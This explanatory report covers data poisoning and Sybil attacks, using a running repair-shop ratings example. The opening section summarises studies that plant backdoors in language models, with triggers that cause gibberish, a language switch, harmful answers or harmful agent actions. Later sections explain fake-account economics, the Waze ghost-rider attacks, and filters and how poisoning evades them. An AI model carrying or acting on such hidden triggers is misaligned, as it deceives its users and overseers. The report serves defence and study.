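Researchers used to describe these attacks on language models by the percentage of training text that an attacker plants. Large models learn from so much text that even 0.1% of it would be an enormous amount to plant. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether the percentage is the right measure in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*.

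The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, in four sizes ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Larger models received proportionally more text, as is common practice. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then random word fragments. The aim was to create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only after the trigger. In this case, the behaviour was producing gibberish.

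The backdoor worked in models of every size with 250 documents, but it did not work with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The largest model was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not protect it.

This result fits the repair-shop arithmetic because the records that bear on the target are those containing the trigger phrase, and the attacker wrote all of them. Adding clean text doesn't dilute them, since none of it shows what should follow the trigger. Similarly, under Hardt and colleagues' formula for coordinated groups, even a tiny group is guaranteed to succeed against an ideal classifier if no ordinary record carries the group's signal. Real training is less efficient, and Souly and colleagues suspect that poisoned text has to appear in a certain number of separate training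 steps before a model learns the behaviour.

They found the same pattern in two other settings. In one, they continued training an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters so that a trigger made it switch from English to German. In the other, they retrained a finished chatbot on examples that taught it to answer harmful requests whenever a trigger was present. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on this second attack. The second setting is closer to that of a company that adjusts its chatbot using records from users or contractors, where an attacker may find it easy to supply a few hundred records.

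The figure of 250, however, applies to one simple behaviour in models that are small by today's standards, and the researchers put the documents straight into the training data. They did not test whether the gibberish backdoor survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In the language-switching experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect.

### Follow-up studies in 2026

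An attacker who wants to get 250 documents into the training data would have to try planting comments on about 190,000 web pages, at the 0.13% success rate estimated in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*. The researchers give a range of 100,000 to a million pages to allow for lower success rates, and they consider this feasible with automated commenting.

The same study tested having a language model rewrite the collected text before training, as some developers do. Rewriting removed the gibberish poison but preserved about two-thirds of the planted claims that favoured one company over another. The 250-document figure is based on gibberish poison, which is therefore one of the easier kinds to filter out.

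In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether planted behaviour survives later training. They poisoned only the first stage, then used clean data to turn models of up to 4 billion parameters into agents that operate a computer. The planted behaviour, a harmful action rather than gibberish, survived every later stage. When 0.1% of the first-stage text was poisoned, the largest model carried out the action at least once in 32 tries on 93% of prompts with one type of trigger and 10.5% of prompts with another.

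At lower doses they tested only the weaker type of trigger. With 2,500 documents, ten times the earlier figure, the action appeared on 1.4% of prompts. This came from a single training run, and a larger dose had produced an even lower rate, so the number is little more than a sign that the effect had not vanished. It does suggest that 250 documents would not be enough for every behaviour. However, the attack grew stronger with model size in all their tests, and their largest model was much smaller than the leading commercial ones.

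Overall damage follows a different rule. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how much worse a model becomes at predicting ordinary, clean text when a share ε of its training text is corrupt. The loss of quality Δ roughly followed

Δ ≈ C × εᵃ

where C and a are constants fitted to the results. Here clean text does dilute the poison. If an attacker's contribution stays fixed while the dataset grows tenfold, ε falls by a factor of ten, and so does the damage if a is 1. If a is 2, the damage falls by a factor of 100.

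Halder and colleagues prove that a should normally be 2 if the model's best solution shifts smoothly as poison enters the data. In their experiments, the values were not whole numbers and changed with model size and training length. An operator therefore cannot assume that a constant measured on someone else's model will hold for their own.

It is safer to measure the effect directly, as both teams did with the leaderboard. The repair-shop platform could copy its stored ratings, add 10, 20, 40 and 80 false ratings of five for one shop, retrain its recommendation model on each copy and record how many more customers would see that shop. It should repeat this for shops with few ratings and for shops whose scores are close to those of the shops ranked next to them, since these will need the fewest false records. It should also test false accounts that rate other shops normally, because in a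 recommendation model, as with the Bradley-Terry scores, a record about one item can affect the results for another.

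## Limiting fake accounts and the volume each account can submit

A limit of one rating per account would not stop the repair shop's owner from adding 75 false ratings, because the owner could open 75 accounts. This is a Sybil attack, in which one actor poses as many contributors. Rules that apply to each account separately, such as a cap on votes or a suspension for cheating, offer little protection if new accounts are easy and cheap to open.

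*The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) introduced the term for an attack in which one party poses as many, and showed why a network of strangers has trouble preventing it. If a system makes every newcomer solve a computational puzzle within a time limit, an attacker with 50 times the computing power of the weakest honest participant can pass as 50 participants. If the system doesn't test everyone at the same moment, the attacker can reuse the same computer for one identity after another, without limit. When a system instead requires three existing members to vouch for each newcomer, an attacker who gets three identities in can use them to admit any number of others.

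Douceur concluded that a large system needs a trusted authority, which may be implicit, to tie each identity to one participant. For example, a system that recognises computers by keys built into their hardware relies on whoever issued the keys. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* adds that the authority must give each participant exactly one identity. Few customers would prove their identity to such an authority just to review a brake repair, so the platform has to settle for making extra accounts take more money or effort than they are worth.

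### What a fake account costs

Many platforms text a code to a new user's phone to confirm the account. Sellers with thousands of SIM cards receive these codes for people who want fake accounts. Researchers at Cambridge track the sellers' prices for more than 500 platforms. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* (2025) reports that in the year to July 2025, one verification cost an average of $0.26 in the United States, $0.10 in the United Kingdom and $0.08 in Russia, but $3.24 in Australia and $4.93 in Japan.

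At the US price, the owner's 75 accounts would cost $19.50, far below the $750 assumed earlier. When the researchers tried to verify fake US Facebook accounts, one big provider's numbers worked 21% of the time and another's over 90%. Much of the difference came from the type of number. Virtual numbers are cheap, but many platforms now block them, while a number on a physical SIM card looks like any other customer's. If only 21% of the owner's purchases worked and the seller gave no refunds, the 75 accounts would still cost only about $93.

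The researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to the cost of SIM cards and to rules requiring photo identification. If a platform accepts phone numbers from any country, an attacker can buy them where they are cheapest. Accepting only Japanese numbers would raise the cost of 75 verifications to about $370.

### What each check costs and whom it excludes

An operator can ask for more than a phone number, but the stricter checks also turn away honest contributors or collect more about them.

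| Check | Cost to an attacker | Whom it shuts out | Effect on privacy | How attackers get round it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email address | Almost nothing | Almost nobody | Slight | Automatic registration, or addresses bought in bulk |
| Phone number | Cents in most places, dollars in a few | People who share a phone or have none | Ties records to a number that often identifies a person | Rented numbers |
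| Payment or proof of purchase | Whatever part of the payment doesn't come back | Customers who paid in cash or outside the platform | Reveals what people buy | Buying from oneself |
| Device attestation | A real phone for every few accounts | People with old or modified phones | Can tie several accounts to one device | Racks of real phones |
| Identity document | The price of a stolen or borrowed identity | People without papers, or with reason to hide their names | Severe if the documents leak | Accounts that someone else has already verified |
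| Proof of personhood | Paying another person to enrol | People who can't reach an enrolment point or refuse a body scan | Can hide names, but may need biometric data | Renting or buying real people's credentials |
| Waiting period | Time, or a higher price for an older account | New customers | Little | Registering accounts long before the attack |
| Rate limit | More accounts | Unusually active honest users | Little | Spreading the work over many accounts |
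| Trust earned over time | Keeping up a record of good behaviour | Newcomers | Requires a long history of each user | Behaving well until the attack |

In device attestation, a chip in the phone signs a statement that the app is unmodified and running on genuine hardware. This is harder to fake than the signals platforms often rely on. *Ghost Riders* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2018) lists free generators of phone serial numbers and services that pay people to solve CAPTCHAs. An attacker can also make a computer's traffic look like a phone's by sending it through a mobile data plan.

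Proof-of-personhood schemes issue each person one credential, ideally without recording who it belongs to. Some scan the iris to catch anyone who enrols twice. These schemes come closest to the authority Douceur described, but they can't verify that the person using a credential is the one who enrolled. Identity document checks have the same weakness. In *SecuritySnack*, the security firm DomainTools describes a wholesaler of TikTok accounts that have already passed China's real-name check. Paid data labellers also resell their accounts.

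A waiting period stops someone who decides to cheat today but not someone who opened accounts last year. It also makes ready-made accounts more expensive to buy, because older accounts sell for more. Surfshark (2026), which sells privacy software, found prices starting at $0.08 and rising with an account's age and number of followers. Rate limits force an attacker to use more accounts, so they add more to the cost of an attack when each account is expensive. This is why Chatbot Arena's activity limits and logins work best together. If accounts cost 26 cents each, cutting the limit from ten ratings per account to one adds only about $2.34 to the cost of ten ratings.

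### Buying from oneself

The repair-shop platform could accept ratings only from accounts with a completed booking. Suppose the cheapest job costs $40 and the platform keeps a 15% fee. The owner books the job from a fake account, pays $40, does no work and receives $34. Each false rating therefore costs the $6 fee, and 75 of them cost $450 plus the accounts. In general, the cost is

k × (f × p + c)

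for k ratings, where f is the platform's fee as a share of the price, p is the price of the cheapest job that qualifies and c is the price of an account. With accounts at 26 cents, the total is $469.50. A shop that earns $100 on each extra repair would recover this in five repairs.

The platform could count ratings only from jobs of $200 or more, which would raise the fees to $2,250, but it would lose the opinions of everyone who came in for a smaller repair. It could also accept only one rating per payment card. The owner would then have to find more cards, but the rule would cause some inconvenience to families who share a card.

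The same rule protects competitors much better. Each of the 24 one-star ratings needed to pull a competitor below 3.6 would require a $40 job at that competitor's garage. The attacker would have to bring in a car 24 times and spend $960, most of which would go to the competitor.

The platform could use this difference by requiring each account to have had an earlier job at another shop before its ratings count. For 75 accounts, that adds a cost of $3,000 at full price. But if two dishonest owners book with each other and return the money, the extra cost falls to $450 in fees. The rule would also exclude ratings from customers who need only one repair every few years.

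### Fifteen fake drivers on a university campus

Traffic apps can't verify users by checking that they bought something. Waze, a navigation app owned by Google, estimates delays from the positions and speeds of its users' phones. *Exploiting Social Navigation* (Ben Sinai, Partush and colleagues, 2014) describes an attack that used emulators, programs that imitate a phone, to send Waze false locations. Waze required an email address to register but did not check that the address existed.

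Waze told users that their reports would gain influence as they rose through its levels. The researchers therefore simulated driving their fake cars around the Technion campus in Haifa at ordinary speeds for several hours to build a reputation. Yu et al. (2008) had already warned in *SybilGuard* that fake participants could behave well at first and attack later. Good behaviour is a useful test only if it is hard to imitate, and simulating driving takes almost no effort.

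Cars that stood still had no effect on Waze's traffic map, perhaps because Waze treated them as drivers who had not set off yet. Slow cars had no effect either, since traffic on a campus is always slow. A jam appeared when 15 cars travelled at 70 kilometres an hour for 20 minutes, which made the road look fast, and then slowed in stages to 2 kilometres an hour. Waze recommended another route, and the jam stayed on the map for about 20 minutes after the cars had stopped.

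Waze also limited how many hazards one user could report in a short time. The researchers got around the limit by closing the app and logging in as another user, and the earlier reports stayed on the map.

### A thousand simulated cars on one computer

A laptop could run only about ten emulators at once. To see how far an attacker could exceed that, Wang and colleagues worked out the messages that the Waze app exchanges with its server. They routed their own phone's traffic through a computer that could decrypt it, then wrote short scripts that sent the same messages without the app or a phone. One modest server ran 1,000 of these "ghost riders" using 11% of its memory and 2% of its processor. They estimated that an ordinary server could run tens of thousands. One script could also register 1,000 accounts in a day.

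On a road with no real Waze users, a single slow ghost rider was enough to create a jam. To find out what happens when real drivers disagree, the researchers sent groups of slow and fast simulated cars past the same point and compared the speed Waze displayed with the speeds they had sent. The results fitted this formula:

displayed speed = (S × N + A × n)/(N + n)

N is the number of cars in the larger group, S is its speed, n is the number of cars in the smaller group, and A is the average speed of all the cars. With three cars at 10 miles an hour and one at 30, the plain average is 15, but the formula gives 11.25. Giving extra weight to the majority protects the map from a few odd readings, but it helps an attacker who can submit most of the readings.

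To avoid misdirecting anyone while testing on a live service, the researchers chose empty roads in Texas, five other US states and British Columbia, and ran the tests in the small hours. They scanned the surrounding miles for other Waze users and stopped if any came near, which happened twice in the congestion tests. Their university's ethics board approved the study. In the largest test, they sent 1,000 ghost riders along a secluded highway at 15 miles an hour for an hour. Waze showed a jam within five minutes and kept showing it throughout the test, although all 1,000 simulated cars were connecting from a single internet address.

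False jams on Waze did not appear on Google Maps. False accidents and roadworks did, without any verification.

The scripts could also track real drivers by repeatedly asking Waze for the users near a given spot, and most of Google's response addressed this tracking. The researchers contacted the company before November 2014. In October 2015, they noticed that the app had begun to send locations only while the user was driving, which Waze said in its documentation was meant to save energy. After the news site Fusion reported the research in April 2016, Waze disabled social features in old versions of the app and encoded its messages, which the researchers decoded within a day. Waze then worked with the researchers, removed details that identified the same user across trips, and began checking phone numbers. The phone check is the change most relevant to fake traffic, but the researchers passed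 it with a temporary number.

### Phones that vouch for each other

Wang and colleagues proposed a defence that relies on something a script cannot do, which is to meet another driver. It works as follows:

1. When two phones appear to be within about 80 metres of each other, the Waze server gives one of them a random string to broadcast as the name of a Wi-Fi network.
2. The other phone tells the server which name it hears. A correct answer shows that the phones are close together, and the server records a link between the two accounts. One successful check can stand for months.
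3. Over time, these links form a graph of who has met whom, in which repeated meetings count for more. The server also links phones to a few trusted points, such as hotel Wi-Fi networks at known locations.
4. An algorithm called SybilRank starts at the trusted points and takes short random walks along the links. It scores each account by how likely a walk is to end there, adjusted for the account's number of links.
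5. Waze investigates the accounts with the lowest scores, or gives their reports less weight.

An attacker can make simulated cars report any number of meetings with each other. But these cars connect to real drivers only through phones that the attacker physically carries around, so few walks reach them. Fake cars therefore gain little by vouching for each other, which avoids the weakness Douceur found in vouching. The trusted points serve as the authority.

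In driving tests at about 65 miles an hour, the Wi-Fi check succeeded 98% of the time when the cars were less than 80 metres apart, and less than 10% of the time beyond 140 metres. The researchers tested the detection only on a simulated graph, with 10,000 real drivers and 1,000 fake ones. If the attacker connected all the fakes through one real phone, SybilRank ranked a randomly chosen fake below a randomly chosen real driver more than 98% of the time, even after that phone had collected 50,000 links to real users. Smaller groups of fakes were somewhat harder to find, and the figure for a group of 20 was 90%.

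The attacker could defeat the method by carrying 500 phones around to meet people, which lowered the figure to 50%, no better than chance, but that is a large expense for someone who started with one server. New drivers with no links would also get low scores at first, and Wang and colleagues suggested giving their reports less weight until they had made a trip. The Wi-Fi names change so that bystanders can't use them to track a phone, but the company would hold a record of which users had been near each other.

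One real phone might also answer the Wi-Fi check on behalf of many simulated ones. Eryonucu and Papadimitratos (2024), in *Detecting Mobile Crowdsensing Sybil Attackers via Presence Verification*, designed a Bluetooth check for this stronger attacker. In each round, half the phones in an area broadcast and the other half measure the strength of the signals, which falls with distance d as P × K/dᵃ. Here P is the broadcasting power, while K and a depend on the equipment and surroundings. If two listeners are at distances d₁ and d₂ from a broadcaster, the ratio of their readings is

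(d₂/d₁)ᵃ

The power cancels out, so the ratio depends on where the broadcaster is. If two accounts keep producing the same ratios across different listeners and rounds, they are probably running on one phone. In simulations, the method remained accurate even when nearly half of the accounts present were fake.

### Ninety-nine real phones in a handcart

In 2020, the artist Simon Weckert published a video of a handcart full of phones rolling through Berlin while Google Maps showed heavy traffic on the empty streets behind it. Android Authority's *One year, 99 phones* (2020) reports that each of the 99 phones had its own Google account and SIM card. Weckert spent more than a year gathering them. Manufacturers and shops refused to take part, so he borrowed phones and accounts from friends and rented the rest of the phones for a day.

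Every phone in the cart was genuine and really was moving slowly down the street, so phone verification and device attestation would have accepted them all. *ARGUS* proposes a newer method for spotting emulated and mass-managed phones, which examines 24 hours of battery level, temperature and charging. It would probably have accepted them too, because phones borrowed from friends would show an ordinary day's use. The borrowed phones would also have had many past meetings in a graph like the one Wang and colleagues proposed. The Bluetooth check might have detected that 99 users were all in one spot, but passengers on a bus might produce the same result.

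The main obstacles were cost and traffic. According to Android Authority's *A guy carted 99 phones around to create traffic jams* (2020), the jam appeared only while the cart kept moving, and a single car passing at normal speed cleared it. Weckert has not said when he did it, so nobody can check the video against other traffic data. However, an engineer on Google Maps thought the trick was possible, and others repeated it with as few as 20 phones. Google replied that it enjoyed creative uses of its maps.

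### What has changed on the maps since

Google now owns the best-known targets of these attacks but publishes little about how it protects them. Söderhäll, Alimadadi and Papadimitratos wrote in *On the Impact of Sybil-based Attacks on Mobile Crowdsensing for Transportation* (2025) that no commercial navigation service had, as far as they knew, adopted any method to prevent or detect Sybil attacks. They list a 2022 attack on Google Maps as successful. A company could be using such methods without disclosing them, and the phone check on Waze is an exception to their statement if simple sign-up checks count.

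Hazard reports still depend on other users. Alvi (2026), in *How Do GPS Apps Like Google Maps Know When There's Police Ahead?*, explains that Google Maps combines its own drivers' reports with Waze's and asks other drivers to confirm them. Unconfirmed reports normally expire, according to McNeal (2026) in *Google Maps is flooded with incident reports that won't go away*. Confirmation is useful if the confirming users are independent. Wang and colleagues found that two "not there" responses in a row removed a report from Waze, and that an attacker could keep a false report active by having more fake cars thank the one that submitted it.

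Errors on a map don't prove that an attack took place. McNeal describes a glitch in October 2026 that left old reports on Google Maps for hours or days. Engadget's *Google Maps falsely told drivers in Germany that roads across the country* (2025) covers a few hours in May 2025 when the app showed motorways as closed. The cause was unclear.

Because misdirecting real drivers would be unethical, Söderhäll and colleagues measured the harm in a simulation of Ingolstadt, Germany, with 187,500 vehicles over a day. Half the drivers used a navigation app that averaged reported speeds and had no defence against fake cars. Across 54 attacks, fake cars made up about 3% of the app's users but 76% of those on the targeted roads. Drivers who avoided these roads took 20% longer on average over the part of their route that changed. The researchers' summary is too broad in applying the 20% to the app's users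 in general, because those who stayed on the targeted roads showed no clear effect.

They also tested how many fake cars it took to divert one driver. One was enough on roads with no other users of the app, but it took between four and twelve on three stretches where real users were driving.

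## Checking whether submitted records are plausible

A real customer's account can still submit a false rating, so the platform has to check the ratings as well as the accounts. It makes sense to start with the checks that need the least computation, so that the more demanding ones have fewer records to process. The simplest checks examine a record's format, and the most demanding retrain a model to measure the record's effect on it.

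### Format, duplicates and timing

A format check confirms that a rating is a whole number from one to five, that the shop exists and that the date is not in the future. It takes almost no effort and catches software faults and careless attackers, but all 75 of the owner's false ratings of five would pass.

A duplicate check looks for two ratings of the same booking, or for reviews that share long runs of text. The owner can avoid it by leaving star ratings without text or by having a language model reword each review.

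The timing of fake ratings is harder to disguise. If each shop receives an average of one honest rating a week, arriving at random, it would get five or more in the same week about once every 270 weeks. If the platform investigated every such week, it would have about 38 false alarms a year across its 200 shops. An owner who posted 75 ratings in one day would set off the alarm at once.

Spreading the false ratings out is safer for the owner, but honest ratings keep arriving and pull the score down. At two false ratings a week, the owner would need 60 weeks and 120 false ratings to reach 4.2, and would probably set off the alarm about five times. At one a week, it would take 300 weeks. A timing check can therefore make an attack very slow even if it never identifies a false rating.

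### When one party supplies every field

Consistency checks compare the fields of a single submission. For example, a retail chain might forecast demand from its branches' reports of sales, returns and net sales, and check that sales minus returns equals net sales. If the true figures are 100, 8 and 92, a branch that raises only its sales figure to 110 fails the check, but it passes if it also raises net sales to 102.

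Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, proved a general form of this result. A grid's control centre estimates the state of the grid, such as the voltage angle at each junction, from meter readings. In a simplified linear model, the readings are

z = Hx + e

where z is the list of readings, x is the list of unknown quantities and e is the list of measurement errors. H is a matrix, or table of numbers, that converts any state of the grid into the readings the meters should show. It depends on the grid's layout and the electrical properties of its lines.

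The control centre finds the estimate x̂ that best fits the readings. It then calculates the residual, z − Hx̂, the gap between the actual readings and those the estimate implies. If the residual is too large, the centre assumes some readings are bad.

An attacker who wants to shift the estimate by c adds a = Hc to the readings. These are exactly the changes the meters would show if the grid itself had changed by c, so the best estimate becomes x̂ + c. The new residual is

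(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

The residual is the same as before, so the false readings pass whenever the true ones would have passed, however large c is.

The branch's report has the same structure. The vector x consists of sales and returns, and H converts them into the three reported figures. Choosing c = (10, 0) gives a = (10, 0, 10), which adds 10 to both sales and net sales.

This attack is hard to carry out on a real grid because the attacker must know H, which is hard to obtain, and control the right meters. Liu and colleagues simulated a grid with 300 junctions and 1,122 meters, and found that an attacker usually needed to control 10 meters to give one quantity a chosen false value. A dishonest branch has a much easier task because its H is a subtraction that anyone can work out from the form, and it fills in every field itself. The scripts that simulated cars on Waze also filled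 in every field of each report, so they could easily keep positions and speeds consistent.

### A field the submitter does not control

At least one field has to come from a source that the submitter cannot change. Suppose all the branch's customers pay by card and the chain gets the sales total directly from the payment processor. The branch cannot add 10 to the processor's total, so any inflated sales it reports will not match.

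The branch could still hide some of its returns. A report of 100, 3 and 97 agrees with the processor's sales total and passes the subtraction check, because the processor's figure doesn't include returns. To catch this, the chain would also need refund figures from the processor. In general, the outside figures must be enough on their own to work out every quantity in x, because the submitter can change any quantity they leave undetermined.

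Outside figures rarely match submitted records exactly. If the chain allows a 5% difference because some customers pay cash, the branch can inflate its sales by about 5% and still pass the check. The outside source also has to be independent. A booking company that copies its job records from the shop would only repeat the shop's claims.

Checking records against outside sources works better for facts than for opinions. A payment record can confirm that a customer paid for a brake repair, but no outside source can confirm that the customer's four-star rating was their real opinion.

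### Removing outliers

Without an independent source, operators often discard records that look unusual. For star ratings, this can make the problem worse. If the platform drops every rating more than 1.5 stars from a shop's mean, the shop with the 3.6 mean loses ten honest one-star ratings and ten honest two-star ratings but keeps every five-star rating, which is only 1.4 above the mean. Its score rises to 4.13 even though the owner hasn't submitted anything.

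Outlier filters are more useful for records with many measurements, such as images or text. *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, by Steinhardt, Koh and Liang, gives a way to calculate how much protection they offer. In its main example, the filter finds the centre of each class, such as the average of all positive film reviews, and discards any record too far from the centre of its labelled class before a model trains on the rest.

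The calculation uses a model's loss, a number that measures how badly the model fits a record and is never negative. For any model θ, let

U(θ) = A(θ) + ε × M(θ)

where A(θ) is the model's average loss on the honest records, M(θ) is its largest loss on any record the filter would accept, and ε is the number of false records per honest one. Training chooses the model with the lowest total loss on honest and false records together, so the trained model's total, divided by the number of honest records, cannot exceed U(θ) for any θ. Its average loss on the honest records alone cannot exceed U(θ) either. The smallest U(θ) that the defender can find is therefore an upper limit on the damage, whichever false records the attacker chooses.

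An algorithm lowers U(θ) by repeatedly picking the acceptable record that the current model fits worst, then adjusting the model. The records it picks also form a working attack, so the defender can compare the limit with the damage that attack causes.

The limit holds only if the model's loss on honest training records is close to its loss on new ones, which requires enough data, and if discarding honest outliers doesn't change the model much. It also applies to overall error, so it is of little use for judging an attack on one shop.

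Steinhardt and colleagues tested the method on simple classifiers that sort records into two classes:

| Task | How the filter finds the centres | False records per 100 honest | Error on new records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten 1s and 7s | From the true distribution | 30 | At most 4% in the attacks tried; limit of 7% |
| Photos of dogs and fish | From the true distribution | 30 | At most 4% in the attacks tried; limit of 10% |
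| Positive and negative film reviews | From the true distribution | 3 | 23%, up from 12% |
| Handwritten 1s and 7s | From the poisoned data | 30 | 40% |

Film reviews were much easier to attack because text has many features, most of them irrelevant to the classification. This gives an attacker more ways to do harm without moving far from the centre.

The 40% in the last row is the most relevant figure for an operator, who cannot know the true centres and has to calculate them from the data received. An attacker who adds enough false records can move these centres and so change what the filter accepts. When the attacker added no more than five false records per 100 honest ones, the researchers could still guarantee low error on both image tasks.

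### Attacks designed to pass the filters

Common filters stop many attacks that are not designed to evade them, but an attacker can plan for the filters. Researchers designed attacks to evade five types of filter at once, including those that discard records far from their nearest neighbours and those that discard records the model fits badly. With three false records per 100 honest ones, these attacks raised a spam classifier's error from 3% to 24% and a film-review classifier's from 12% to 29%. One method was to place false records close together, so that each had near neighbours and looked normal.

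The attackers in the main tests knew the honest training data and the test records used to measure error. The most robust attack still raised the spam classifier's error to 19% when the attacker did not know the test records.

Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026), in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, extended this work to regression, in which a model predicts a number such as a house price. Their attacker chooses false records to maximise

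α × (error of the trained model) − (1 − α) × (risk of detection)

When α is 1, the attacker cares only about damage. Lower values keep the false records within the normal scatter of honest ones, so each record does less harm and the attacker needs more of them.

The researchers tested existing filters on data about loans, heart disease, house prices and household energy use. When α was 0.1, most filters made the model less accurate than it was with no filter. When there are many false records, the model can fit them better than the honest ones, so the filter discards honest records instead. The researchers had also set most of the filters to discard 40% of the data regardless of how much was false, which may explain some of the lost accuracy.

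The BayesClean defence fits a model that gives each prediction a margin of uncertainty, σ. It accepts records within 0.5σ of the prediction, flags those between 0.5σ and 1.5σ for inspection, and rejects those further away. Records that disagree with each other make σ larger, which widens the range of values the filter accepts. BayesClean needs neither a set of trusted records nor an estimate of how many records are false.

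BayesClean did better than most other filters once false records exceeded 20% to 30% of the data. Such a high share is plausible if an attacker takes over many sensors with the same security flaw, but it would be unusual across a whole ratings platform. BayesClean was less effective for neural networks and sometimes made them worse. The researchers discarded every flagged record in their tests. In bell-shaped data, 31% of honest values lie more than 0.5σ above the prediction, so many of the discarded records were probably honest.

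Text can be even harder to filter. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) found in *Phantom Transfer* that poisoned training text could still change a model's behaviour after each of the 11 data-level defences they tested.

### Testing each record on trusted data

An operator can also directly measure how a new record affects a model. In 2008, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues proposed such a defence, called Reject On Negative Impact (RONI), in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*. They designed it for SpamBayes, a free spam filter that learned from the words in users' mail.

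Their attack, like the Dalhousie tests of 2004, used spam full of ordinary words to make the filter misclassify legitimate mail. When attack emails made up 1% of the training messages and each contained 90,000 words common in online discussion groups, the filter misclassified 36% of legitimate mail.

The attack emails made up only 2% of messages but contained about 6.4 times as many words as all the original mail. A simple limit on message length would have stopped them, although the researchers noted that an attacker could adapt to checks on size.

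RONI tests each incoming message as follows:

1. Draw 20 existing messages for training and 50 for testing.
2. Train one filter on the 20 messages and another on the same 20 plus the new message.
3. Compare the two filters' mistakes on the 50 test messages.
4. Do this five times with different samples, and reject the new message if it causes much more harm than usual.

Adding an attack email reduced the number of legitimate test messages that the filter recognised by at least 6.8 on average, out of about 25. Adding an ordinary spam message reduced it by 4.4 at most. A threshold between these figures caught every attack email and rejected none of the 120 ordinary messages. Because all 120 were spam, this small preliminary test doesn't show how often RONI would reject legitimate mail.

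RONI failed against attacks aimed at a single message. For example, a contractor could send a customer spam containing a rival firm's name and products, so that the customer's filter would hide the rival's bid. In one test, an attacker who guessed 30% of the words in a target message changed its classification 60% of the time. RONI could not distinguish these attack emails from ordinary spam, because the target message had not yet arrived and so was not among the test messages.

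A similar weakness would help the repair shop's owner. The first false rating of five raises the shop's mean by only 0.014, and each later one raises it by less, so testing each rating separately would reveal almost nothing. The platform could test all of a shop's recent ratings together, but a real improvement in the shop's work would have the same effect on the score.

RONI also needs clean messages to sample from and ten small training runs for each new message. Those runs are quick for a filter that counts words but impractical for a large language model. Limits built into training make it unnecessary to judge each record separately.

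### Requiring evidence from many sources

Some systems accept a pattern only after seeing it from enough different sources. *WAPP* (2026) tests this idea on a website firewall that learns from live traffic which values are normal in each form field, then blocks anything else. An attacker can send malicious requests while the firewall is learning, so that it treats them as normal.

After learning from clean traffic, the firewall blocked all ten test attacks on one username field. When 0.2% of the training traffic was malicious, it let through 17% of attacks on average. It let through half at 0.5% and all of them at 1%.

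The researchers then added seven trust signals. Three require at least 50 internet addresses, at least 50 observations and at least 12 hours of activity. Two exclude requests that another security tool has flagged and requests that the website did not answer successfully. A sixth limits the volume from any one address, but this limit made no difference in the tests. The seventh allows a special character, such as a comma or slash, in a field only if it appears in at least 90% of the values seen there.

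Together, the signals raised the researchers' resilience score from 53% to 90%, compared with 62% for an older method. The score combines the share of attacks that get through with the share of learned rules that let through at least one attack. On its own, requiring many addresses raised the score only to 57%, while the rule on special characters raised it to 74%.

An attacker can also fake many sources. In one test, the simulated attacker used 60 addresses over more than 12 hours, which met the requirements for both addresses and time. The attack still failed because the special character it needed never appeared in more than half the values. The study used three test applications with artificial traffic, so the figures may differ on a busy public website.

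### Who bears the cost of false rejections

The rule on special characters also blocked many honest users. On the username field, the firewall rejected 28 of 43 legitimate names. On a comment field, it rejected "Great product, arrived on time!" because of the comma and the exclamation mark. When the researchers lowered the required share for usernames from 90% to 10%, the firewall accepted all 43 names and still blocked all 13 real attacks, though it let through two harmless test inputs that it had previously blocked.

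When false records are rare, a check that wrongly rejects only a small share of honest records can still affect many people. Suppose a check catches 60 of the owner's 75 false ratings but also rejects 2% of the platform's 20,000 honest ones. It would reject 400 honest ratings, and only about one in eight rejected ratings would be false.

These errors mostly affect people whose true records are unusual. If a good mechanic leaves a shop, the first customers to notice will give ratings that don't fit the shop's history. A filter that discards those ratings keeps the old score in place and leaves later customers uninformed. New shops also suffer more, since losing one honest rating out of ten matters far more than losing one out of a thousand. If the platform penalises shops for suspicious ratings, a dishonest owner could post obvious fakes for a rival to get it penalised.

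The operator can reduce the harm by holding doubtful records for review, as BayesClean's middle category allows, and by letting customers appeal with an invoice. The operator can safely explain format errors in full because the format isn't secret. Explaining a statistical rejection in detail would help honest customers but also teach attackers how to pass the check.

To estimate the rate of false rejections, the operator can investigate a random sample of rejected records and compare the results for different groups, such as new and established shops. The sample needs to include the full variety of honest records. *WAPP* gave a high confidence score to the rule that blocked 28 of 43 usernames, and its first test values contained too few kinds of characters to reveal the problem.

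## Checking the work of paid contributors

Most people who label data for money have no stake in what the model learns from it. They earn more by finishing more tasks, so some of them guess or paste in a chatbot's answers, which harms the model unintentionally. The repair-shop platform has this problem when it pays people to label reviews as genuine or fake, because someone who picks labels at random earns as much per review as someone who reads the reviews. Random labels also don't favor any particular shop, so they lack a pattern like the run of fives that can expose a dishonest shop owner.

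### Spam in Scale AI's work for Google

Scale AI, a US company, sells labelled data to AI developers and hires the labellers as independent contractors through its platforms Remotasks and Outlier. Its Bulba Experts programme, which helped train Google's AI systems, was supposed to use specialists in the relevant fields. Contributors flooded the programme with spam between March 2023 and April 2024, according to internal documents obtained by Inc. magazine (Landymore, *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into*). The documents described the spam as "writing gibberish, writing incorrect information, GPT-generated thought processes".

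Former contractors told Inc. that many spammers got paid because there were too many to catch. A former manager who approved work at Remotasks said that nobody checked whether contributors had the degrees that clients required, and recalled the company assigning 800 spammers to one team at once. Some people Scale AI removed came back by using a VPN, which hides a user's real location. The company's countermeasures were crude. It told staff in memos to refuse or remove contributors from certain countries, including Egypt, Kenya, Pakistan and Venezuela, and advised supervisors to run submissions through ZeroGPT, a tool for detecting chatbot text.

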